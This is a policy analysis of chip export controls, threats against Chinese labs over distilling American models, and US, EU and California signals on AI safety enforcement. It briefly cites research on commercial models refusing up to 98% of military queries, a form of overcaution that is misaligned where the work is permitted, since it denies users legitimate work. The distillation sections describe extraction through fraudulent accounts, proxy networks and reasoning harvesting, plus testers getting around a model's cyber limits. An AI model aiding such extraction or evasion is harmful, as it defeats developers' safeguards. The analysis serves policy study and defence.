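BIS (2026) announced the rule on Sunday 15 November, and it took effect on Thursday 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points on BIS's measure of processing power, or roughly 760 H200 chips. Operators must count linked data centres together. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees.

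Customers whose ultimate parent is American are exempt from the separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil only if the exporter files reports.

The table compares how much warning buyers had of this rule and of the earlier controls.

| Control | Warning from plans or leaks | Official notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines, 2023 | From March | Two months, plus four under existing licences |
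| Nvidia chips for China, 2023 | From June | Six days, instead of the 30 announced |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2024 | From July | Four weeks |
| Nvidia's H20, 2025 | From January | None |
| Remote access, 2026 | From August at the latest | Four days, plus 90 for existing services |

The leaks eventually set off a rush. On 12 November, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad before Washington tightened the rules (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). Its three unnamed sources said the companies feared that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive would prompt new limits. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) adds from the same story that one large cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity and others had already approached data centre operators.

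Reports of a draft had been circulating since August, but the sources linked the rush to the scandal. Chinese companies may have seen Washington reverse itself too often to trust a leaked draft, and begun to believe it only when members of Congress were demanding action. If so, officials can use the timing of a rush to estimate roughly when buyers start to believe a warning.

Companies that rushed to buy first gained little under the rule. An operator that was already supplying significant computing to Chinese companies before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". A company that signed a one-year rental contract on 12 November can therefore count on only about 14 weeks of computing. Operators also need a licence to switch chips imported for other customers to Chinese ones, so they can't avoid the rule that way.

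The penalty under the 90-day provision is the loss of future chips, and the operator's existing ones keep working. It therefore matters much less to an operator that intends to run its current chips until they wear out than to one planning to buy Nvidia's next generation. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements contestable, so an operator might challenge a penalty based on them.

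### How labs, data centres and Malaysia reacted

Within days, Chinese labs were expecting delays. Moonshot forecast that the time between its releases could double, but this assumes that it loses all its overseas computing, which the rule does not require, since BIS can grant licences. Z.AI's case shows how hard it is to isolate the rule's effect. According to The Business Times, the company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had already fallen behind, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but a person familiar with the matter said the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI faces this risk even though existing services can continue until February, perhaps because its computing suppliers have started to withdraw early or because it was counting on new capacity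 that it can no longer get.

Data centre operators in Asia began looking for other tenants. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing capacity. Jain said operators with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to sell it to American buyers. The startup's index for Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November.

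The rule can't explain all of that fall, because the price was already dropping in October. Even after the fall, renting a B300 cost 58% more than a year earlier. An exchange for computing also stands to gain from attention to price swings. But a fall makes sense, since excluding Chinese customers leaves more chips for everyone else, including American labs.

South-east Asia is especially exposed to the rule because companies there often build data centres to rent out. The Business Times reports that companies built only 16% of the region's data centres for their own use, compared with 48% in the United States. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominate the rental market, and considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

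Investors reacted on the first trading days after the announcement. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in MN Holdings fell as much as 19.35% on 17 November. One stock's low for the day overstates the losses, but such a large fall suggests that the rule surprised investors despite three months of leaks. The surprise may have been the licence requirement for the five countries, because the leaked plans had mostly concerned Chinese use of remote computing. Morrison Foerster notes that companies had expected some parts of the rule but not others.

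Malaysia had a lot at stake, with 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *Sudden chill amid a boom*, 2026). On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with the new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government was still asking Washington what the rule meant and planned to notify 117 approved projects once it had an official answer.

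By 1 December Malaysia's position had hardened. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The part he accepted burdens Malaysia least, since American companies are exempt from the new country-based licence. Washington can refuse a licence for chips that have yet to arrive without Malaysia's consent, but it needs Malaysian help to find out who is using the chips already there.

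Nvidia also stopped some sales that the rule may allow. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that the company told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments. A seller that can face penalties for what it should have known about a customer has good reason to pause sales until it has checked, and Nvidia could not have finished those checks in the four days before the rule took effect. Short notice helps prevent a rush to buy, but the resulting suspension may also delay shipments to customers with no Chinese tenants.

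The plan to put export controls in the annual defence bill is another public warning. Wen (2026) was already alerting readers in the region to it on 18 November, in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*. Congress can't surprise anyone the way BIS can, because it debates its bills in public for months. A statutory ban therefore gives buyers time to stock up, unless the goods already need a licence. Blackwell chips do, so a Chinese company that expects Congress to ban their sale can't simply buy them first.

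### China's register of AI exports

China faced the same problem on 16 October 2026, when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Model parameters are even easier to move early, because a company can send them abroad in an afternoon and needs to do so only once. A company that believed the proposal could export whatever it wanted before the final list appeared.

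The ministry tried to prevent this by requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration lets the ministry see which companies are hurrying while still giving them time to prepare. It is not a ban, so its effect depends on what companies expect to happen after they register. In the factory example, a buyer who put the chance of a ban at 0.8 gained 48 from buying early and paid 15, for a net gain of 33. If it also had to register, it would still buy early unless it expected to lose more than 33 from the ministry's attention.

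The draft leaves developers another way to rush, because it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A developer that feared a refusal could publish its model before the list became final, if the ministry counted such a release as already public. Publishing would be costly for a company that sells access to a secret model, but many Chinese labs already give their models away. The ministry also said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, which gives companies less reason to hurry.

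BIS could have used a register too. If it had required data centres to report large Chinese customers from August, when the first leaks appeared, it would have known by mid-November how much capacity Chinese companies had reserved. Reuters' sources did not provide that figure. Operators would also have had three months to identify their customers.

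## Threats to punish distillation

The US government has relied mostly on threats to deter distillation, whereas for chips it had rules that it could enforce or suspend. American companies accused Chinese labs of copying their models in February 2026, and officials threatened penalties in April and July. No listing or sanction for distillation appears to have followed by early December. The episode is therefore a fairly clean test of threats without action, although American labs were also tightening their own defences over the same months.

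### The accusations of February 2026

In February OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models and those of other American labs. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' outputs automatically and had used third-party routers to hide where the requests came from.

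Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, attributes to three labs more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
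| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs went through proxy services that resell access from large networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it identified the labs from IP addresses and the technical data attached to each request. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

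If Anthropic is right, labs that copy at this scale are likely to be discovered. In the earlier $10 million example, a lab that put its chance of discovery at 0.9 would stop copying if it expected the government to act on just 28% of discovered cases. It was unclear whether Washington would act at all. Anthropic can't count the campaigns it missed, however, so the true chance of discovery may be lower.

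A threshold based on volume could also fail badly. DeepSeek, the lab that OpenAI accused, made less than 1% of the exchanges, so a limit set at MiniMax's volume would have missed it.

### What the April memorandum commits anyone to

On 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of executive departments and agencies. In it Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, run by foreign entities mainly in China. The memorandum took effect immediately, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). It commits the administration to sharing information with American AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring "a range of measures to hold foreign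 actors accountable". LatestLY's *US Flags Industrial-scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* quotes all four commitments in full.

The first three commitments concern defence, and only the fourth concerns punishment. Officials could fulfil the fourth by holding a meeting, and none of the four has a deadline. Defense One (2026) noted that Kratsios named no company. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, criticised the lack of any detail on penalties or plans for enforcing them. IAPS wanted the White House to say publicly which legal powers each agency would use.

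The memorandum created almost no audience cost because nobody could later accuse the administration of breaking its word. But the administration wrote that it had information about the campaigns, so it can't easily excuse inaction by saying it never knew of any. It can still say that the evidence against a particular lab is weak or that the timing is wrong.

Officials were more specific in private. The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name, and sent Beijing a formal message. In the cheap talk model with two audiences, a private threat to Beijing is the least believable kind, because bluffing in private does the government no harm at home.

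That same day DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, which IAPS thinks probably relied on distillation. DeepSeek must have trained the model before the memorandum appeared, so the release is poor evidence of whether the memorandum deters distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted in O'Brien (2026), *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, that Trump was due to visit Xi in Beijing in mid-May and might not want to strain relations, which gave DeepSeek a reason not to worry.

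### The distillation bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to none on 22 April. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it a week earlier with Moolenaar, the chair of the Select Committee on China. The bill's stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed American models (U.S. House of Representatives, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

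The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which foreign organisations had carried out extraction attacks and which had supplied the false accounts. The department would report to Congress 30 days later and update its findings every year for three years. The government would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The votes on listing and the optional sanctions would come last.

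The bill would require officials to investigate, publish and vote, but not to punish. Publishing the names matters because the evidence behind American listings and sanctions is often classified. Just Security argues that the list would make officials accountable even if no sanctions followed, because Congress could see whom they had named but not sanctioned.

The drawback is that the bill would produce findings slowly. If it became law at the end of December 2026, the first findings would be due in late June 2027, sixteen months after Anthropic published its count. At its usual pace, Moonshot could make two major releases in that time. IAPS thinks annual updates for three years are too few for a field that moves this fast, and would require at least one update a year for five years.

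### The listings held back in June

According to Stan's June report on the stalled Entity List additions, the interagency panel had approved the listings in 2025, before Anthropic published anything, and officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, not of copying American models.

Strictly speaking, then, the administration had not abandoned a threat about distillation. But it had held back the DeepSeek listing, whose grounds most officials would consider graver than copying. A lab could conclude that the administration would probably hold back a listing for distillation too, which would be even worse for Washington. Suppose a lab is sure it would be discovered, and estimates a 0.8 probability that the committee would vote to list it and a 0.2 probability that the White House would then let the listing through. Its p is 0.16, too low to deter it.

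It is also unclear how much a listing hurts a lab, because one Chinese lab has kept developing models after being listed. BIS put Zhipu AI on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. In November 2026 the company, now called Z.AI, was working on a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A listing did not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. If another lab judged from Z.AI's experience that a listing would do it 8 units of harm and copying would bring it 10 units of benefit, it would go on copying even if it were certain to be listed.

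### Kimi K3 and Bessent's threat

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a week Kratsios, Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and State Department Under Secretary Jacob Helberg had accused Chinese companies of theft by distillation. Axios reported that the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July that the government would examine prominent Chinese models for stolen intellectual property. In a post the next day, he said penalties would be possible if covert, large-scale copying was serious enough to "cross the line into IP theft". This condition gave him more discretion than it seems to, because the law is unsettled on whether a model's outputs count as anyone's trade secret. Officials could decide that a lab had copied on a large scale without committing IP theft.

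Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's. The British and American government institutes that test AI models found K3 significantly weaker than other frontier models at cyber tasks. This doesn't rule out distillation by Moonshot, because a distilled model need not match the original at everything. The administration had said in NSTM-4 that copied models equal the originals only on select benchmarks.

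The accusation hurts Washington's credibility whether or not it is true. If it is true, Moonshot apparently kept copying after Anthropic named it in February and American diplomats named it in April. If it is false, Moonshot learned that stopping, or never copying at all, would not protect it from a threat of sanctions.

### Beijing's reply

In its statement of 27 July, China's commerce ministry rejected the charge, arguing that Chinese models had appeared extremely soon after the American ones and that some already led the world. CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, comments that the ministry denied distillation while also calling it widespread in both countries.

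The argument from timing is weak if Anthropic's account of MiniMax is accurate, because a lab that can redirect its copying within a day doesn't need long. The ministry's complaint of a double standard, that American companies distil Chinese models too, has more force. In a related case, Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, publicly acknowledged that it had built its latest product on an open model from Moonshot. Moonshot had published that model for others to use, though, so Anysphere needed no false accounts. American labs are more exposed to the charge, discussed in Just Security, that they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, perhaps sometimes illegally.

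The ministry's promise of "all measures necessary" was as vague on paper as Bessent's threat. It named no measure and left the ministry to judge what would justify one. But it was probably more credible, because only China had recently carried out something similar. China restricted rare earths in October 2025, and Washington suspended the affiliates rule in the deal that followed. Just Security expects minerals to be Beijing's strongest weapon again, since American AI labs sell too little in China for Beijing to hurt them directly.

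### What officials did next

The administration followed up on the defensive half of its April memorandum. In June, according to Government Executive (2026), the president issued a memorandum directing senior officials, including the defence secretary and the head of the NSA, to work with companies to prevent the theft or copying of advanced models. In their joint September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI told companies which tactics to look for and which Chinese firms were using them, as the administration had promised in April.

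The advisory also came close to satisfying Bessent's condition by naming six companies, including Moonshot. Yet Zhou found in mid-October that the government had listed no lab over distillation and had adopted no comprehensive new policy on it. Bessent had not broken a promise, since he had said only that penalties were on the table. But a lab watching since February would have seen officials keep their promises to help American companies without punishing a Chinese one.

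The bill did not get through Congress on its own, so its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, called for penalties that would make distillation attacks "cost more than they yield", which is the condition for deterrence. Huizenga offered the whole bill as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the House's version of the defence bill. According to MeriTalk, the House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, the day of Bessent's post.

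The Senate gave priority to chip controls. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, named three bills that sponsors expected in the Senate text, all about chips or chipmaking equipment. The conservative think tank American Compass later publicised a letter that also asked for three provisions already reported to be in the Senate text, beginning with the AI Overwatch Act. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three export control bills, which appear to be the same ones. If so, the distillation bill will probably have to wait for the new Congress, where its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

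Congress moved towards measures against Chinese models themselves. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Pentagon from buying or using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax but also Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill from October, would extend a similar ban to the whole federal government. These bans would hurt the labs a little, but they would apply to companies for being Chinese, regardless of what they had copied, so a lab could not escape them by stopping distillation.

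### What slowed the Chinese labs

Chinese labs ran into trouble in the autumn of 2026, but the threats do not seem to have caused it. The Business Times attributes much of the trouble, including part of the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, to OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to prevent distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*, also from November, describes pressure from both the US government and American AI companies.

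The sources are anonymous, but the statement about Z.AI deserves some weight. Saying that anti-distillation safeguards delayed a model more or less admits that its developer had been relying on distillation, which Beijing denies. Blaming the American chip rule alone would have been easier.

Zhou describes the changes Anthropic had made by October to protect its models' reasoning, the long text they produce before answering. This text is especially useful for training a student model. Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which could be used to extract the reasoning, and prevented its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It also built a two-stage system to detect bulk copying. Suspected accounts get smaller quotas, then bans, and Anthropic charges for some malicious requests even when it returns nothing useful. Anthropic reports that the volume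 of reasoning outsiders could extract fell by 90% to 99%, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts.

A safeguard reduces the lab's gain from copying, so a threat can deter it with a smaller expected penalty. Suppose a safeguard cuts the useful material the lab gets to a tenth, and its gain falls from 10 to 1. If the penalty is still 40, the lab stops copying once it thinks the probability of punishment exceeds 0.025, instead of 0.25. Even the discouraging estimate of 0.16 would then be enough to deter it.

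However, if a competitor with weaker defences still offered the lab a gain of 7, the threshold would rise to 0.175 and the lab would copy from that competitor instead. This is why Anthropic called on other American developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences.

Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had also reduced its revenue, disrupted some legitimate users and taken a great deal of engineering time. It put the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, but even a rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 10,000 out of ten million honest accounts.

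Private defences may have weakened the government's threat. According to Zhou, David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, suggested that these defences made immediate government intervention less necessary. Officials who agree have one more reason not to act, and a lab that hears this view can lower its estimate of p.

The government could have strengthened these defences without provoking Beijing. Antitrust law makes American labs wary of telling one another about suspicious accounts, and Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little information for this reason. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 joint statement, which reassured companies that antitrust law should not prevent them from sharing information about cyber threats. Such guidance would take the agencies little work, and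 the labs' lawyers could rely on it.

Anthropic described its first countermeasures in February, two months before the memorandum, so the government's threats did not prompt them. Official encouragement may have contributed to the October defences, but a company losing its most valuable outputs to competitors had enough reason to build them anyway.

### Whether the threats reached American buyers

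A threat against Chinese labs could also work by frightening their customers. On 20 July, Axios reported that the administration was considering a ban on all Chinese open models, and officials soon distanced themselves from the report. Some startups urged Washington not to cut off their access, so they evidently thought a ban was possible.

American businesses that used Chinese models lobbied, but there is little sign that they switched. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) described Chinese models as increasingly popular with American businesses because they were cheap and good enough. The article appeared in the week of the threat, too early to show any reaction to it, but five months of accusations had already given customers a reason to worry.

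Companies that sell to the government have more to lose. Both procurement proposals would cover software built on a restricted Chinese model, and the Senate's would also cover "derivative" models that a company had trained from one. Suppose a software company saves $2 million a year by building on Kimi, but would lose $15 million a year in federal contracts if a ban arrived before it could rebuild its product. It should drop Kimi once it thinks the chance of a ban is above about 13%. The FIREWALL Act would require the White House budget office to issue rules within 60 days of enactment, so the company could not count on having time to rebuild. Zhou expects such firms to reduce their reliance on Chinese models even if neither proposal passes. The threat alone would then reduce the Chinese labs' sales, though not their copying.

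### Graduated penalties and the objections to them

A March 2026 article in Just Security proposes making the threat credible by raising penalties in steps and publishing the conditions for reversing each step.

| Step | Measure | What it would add | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entity List entries for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | A presumption that BIS refuses them American goods, including H200 chips | Rented computing, unlisted subsidiaries |
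| 2 | A sanctions order aimed at AI copying | A ban on American cloud companies supplying them with computing for AI training, and sanctions on individual researchers and proxy operators | Foreign cloud companies |
| 3 | Full blocking sanctions | Frozen assets, automatic coverage of majority-owned subsidiaries, penalties for foreign cloud companies that keep serving the labs | Models that people have already downloaded |

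The article argues that starting with full sanctions would invite retaliation and leave Washington with nothing further to threaten. A government is also more likely to impose small penalties. In the earlier example, sanctions on the lab recovered 2 of the government's loss and caused trade fallout of 6, so the government preferred to do nothing. If sanctions on proxy resellers alone also recovered 2 but caused fallout of only 1, the government would gain by acting, even without the threat of embarrassment.

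A smaller penalty deters less. If losing its resellers cost the lab 12, the lab would stop copying only if it thought the probability of that loss was above 0.83. If safeguards had already cut its gain from copying to 1, a probability of just over 0.08 would be enough. Graduated penalties therefore look much more useful alongside strong technical defences than as a substitute for them.

The plan also requires a first step, which the administration has been unwilling to take against DeepSeek even on military grounds. Delays between steps help the labs because they leave time to evade each restriction. Just Security cites Kharon's finding that Chinese technology companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of a listing.

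Just Security concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular lab's work, so officials would be guessing at G when they set the penalty. Labs that copied nothing also benefit from the copying, because they can learn from the techniques and open models that the copying labs publish, and penalties on three companies would not reach them.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want the bill to pass. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) objects that the bill defines the offence largely by breaches of terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies and change often, so a company could in effect rewrite the grounds for federal sanctions. Maldonado would punish deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would have the law explicitly protect academic research,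 security testing and open-source development.

Maldonado also worries about proof, because the government would probably rely on what AI companies told it about their competitors, without independent checks. The proposed remedy is a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, with classified sources left out. This would answer part of Beijing's complaint and make a listing harder to dismiss as a trade measure. However, every published detail of how a company caught a lab would help other labs avoid being caught.

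Supporters of penalties disagree about which law to use. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 already provides for sanctions over trade secret theft. Just Security advises against starting with it, because no court has settled whether model outputs are trade secrets. IAPS proposes that Congress settle this by treating any organisation identified under the new bill as having taken part in such theft. Bessent's phrase "cross the line into IP theft" would then have a definite meaning, and officials could no longer use it to avoid a decision.

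Finally, the U.S. government would need to explain its own conduct. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work. Maldonado cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of militarily relevant queries, and thinks the government may be tempted to use those models to train ones that don't refuse. Distilling a model the government has lawfully bought is different from using false accounts to distill one, but Maldonado wants Congress to write that distinction into the statute before another government compares the two.

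## Signals about enforcing AI safety rules

American officials threatened Chinese labs over distillation for months without punishing any of them. On model safety, by contrast, the Commerce Department acted without public warning in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two of its most advanced models. The European Union and California had passed laws that set compliance dates, and began enforcement later. Many of the same labs had to respond to all three governments.

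### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order on the most capable AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the National Security Agency and other agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a certain score would count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

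An earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, had set the window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies reportedly feared that the longer window would delay their products and stop them from sharing models with allied governments that run their own safety tests. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had opposed the draft, and that OpenAI had supported the order. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. A lab that followed these reports had good reason to think the administration would not require safety tests.

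Section 3(c) of the order provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement, which is narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing of new models that The Washington Times reported. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and BIS can impose a licence requirement by private letter. The passage read like a promise but was, in central bankers' terms, only a forecast, and it proved wrong within ten days.

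### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic, which required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or giving any foreign person access to them (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The requirement also covered access by Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

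Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone. Online providers rarely know their users' nationality, so this was probably the only sure way to comply immediately.

The government did not publish the letter, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to rely on Anthropic's description, which said only that the order cited "national security authorities". Two reasons then emerged. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that in the letter, which Reuters obtained, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. The administration also accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export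 controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a way around the limits Anthropic said it had placed on the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The Commerce Department then relaxed the controls in two steps. By 27 June it had let named organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again without a licence. The department wrote in a letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the letter gave no further detail. On 30 June, Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", citing BIS's evaluation of the risks the models now presented (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

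### What other labs could learn from it

The letter was a much stronger signal than anything Washington had said about distillation, because sending it had real drawbacks for the government. American companies lost access to the models along with everyone else, and the administration had to defend an action that was hard to reconcile with its own order of ten days earlier.

Other labs also had to work out whether the government would treat them the same way. Suppose another American lab had seen a 60% chance that Washington would never block a model over safety, a 20% chance that it would block any lab's unsafe model, and a 20% chance that it would block only Anthropic's. The last was plausible because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The letter ruled out the first possibility and left the other two equally likely, so the lab's estimate of the chance that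 it would be blocked for a similar weakness would have risen from 20% to 50%. A letter to a company on better terms with the White House would have raised that estimate much further.

A higher chance of punishment makes a lab more careful only if the lab knows how to avoid punishment. Suppose a government order would cost a lab 40, and extra safety testing would cost it 5. If the lab knows that an unfixed weakness in its safeguards would trigger an order, testing might cut the chance of one from 0.3 to 0.05. That reduction would be worth 0.25 × 40 = 10, so the lab tests. If the lab doesn't know what triggers an order, it might expect testing to cut the chance only to 0.25. That would be worth 2, less than the cost of testing, so the lab doesn't test.

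This is the critics' main argument. Mayer Brown wrote that the action raised uncertainty for the whole cloud-computing and AI industry, and Axios described the government's approach as part of an "ad hoc" regulatory regime. Six days after the letter, Rep. Liccardo's office published *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter telling Lutnick that his action raised important questions for the broader American AI industry, although the action concerned a single company's models.

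The critics are only partly right, because the government did give two reasons within days, but those reasons call for different precautions. If the problem was Anthropic's weak safeguards, a lab should let outsiders attack its model and fix the weaknesses they find before release. If the problem was foreign intelligence services, a lab should screen its customers, and strong safeguards might not be enough. The withdrawal did not settle which problem it was, because Lutnick did not say what Anthropic had changed. That also left other labs unable to copy Anthropic's commitments.

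The decision also depended on very few people. Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the controls beforehand and that the law did not require them to do so, according to S&P Global (2026). This let Commerce act quickly, but a lab trying to predict the next letter had to guess one secretary's views.

The letter probably made later threats against American labs more believable. It may have pressured them to take part in the voluntary testing scheme, since a lab that refused to share its model early would now wonder whether it would get a letter too. The letter did little to make threats against Chinese labs more believable, because the order worked on Anthropic because it was an American company that obeyed at once. Three weeks after the withdrawal, Bessent threatened Moonshot, a Chinese company that BIS could not instruct to switch anything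 off.

### The European Union's dates

The EU wrote the AI Act's deadlines into the law itself. In early July 2025, leaders of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the act for two years. On 4 July a Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause and no grace period.

Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission had reasons beyond lobbying, because the European bodies that write technical standards were running late and companies would have had to comply without the standards. Under the proposal, the rules would start some months after the standards and other support were ready, and no later than fixed dates in 2027 and 2028.

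The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, they will apply to most high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. The law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

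Companies that had believed the Commission in July 2025 did worse than those that had not. Suppose preparing for a rule that then gets delayed wastes 4, while failing to prepare for one that arrives on time costs 16. If the company puts the chance that the date will hold at q, it should prepare when

16q > 4(1 − q)

or when q is above 0.2. A company that took the spokesperson at his word prepared and lost 4. It will probably set a lower q for December 2027, and if enough companies drop below 0.2, the Commission will again face an industry that isn't ready and demands for more time.

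The Commission could have avoided much of this damage if its spokesperson had said that the date depended on the standards. He could speak only for the Commission, since changing the dates required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

The EU did, however, keep to its schedule for developers of general-purpose models. Their duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

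### The code of practice and the AI Office

The duties of general-purpose model developers are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice that shows how to meet them. It covers transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety. Signing is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

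The labs signed the EU's code about a year before anyone could fine them. A signatory can show that it complies with the law by following the code, while a company that refuses has to prove compliance some other way. This is a reason to sign only if a company expects the duty to last. Meta's competitors would have had little reason to sign when Meta would not if the code had no law behind it, or if they expected the EU to abandon the law. But much of the safety chapter resembles what several labs already did, so signing required less change than it might seem.

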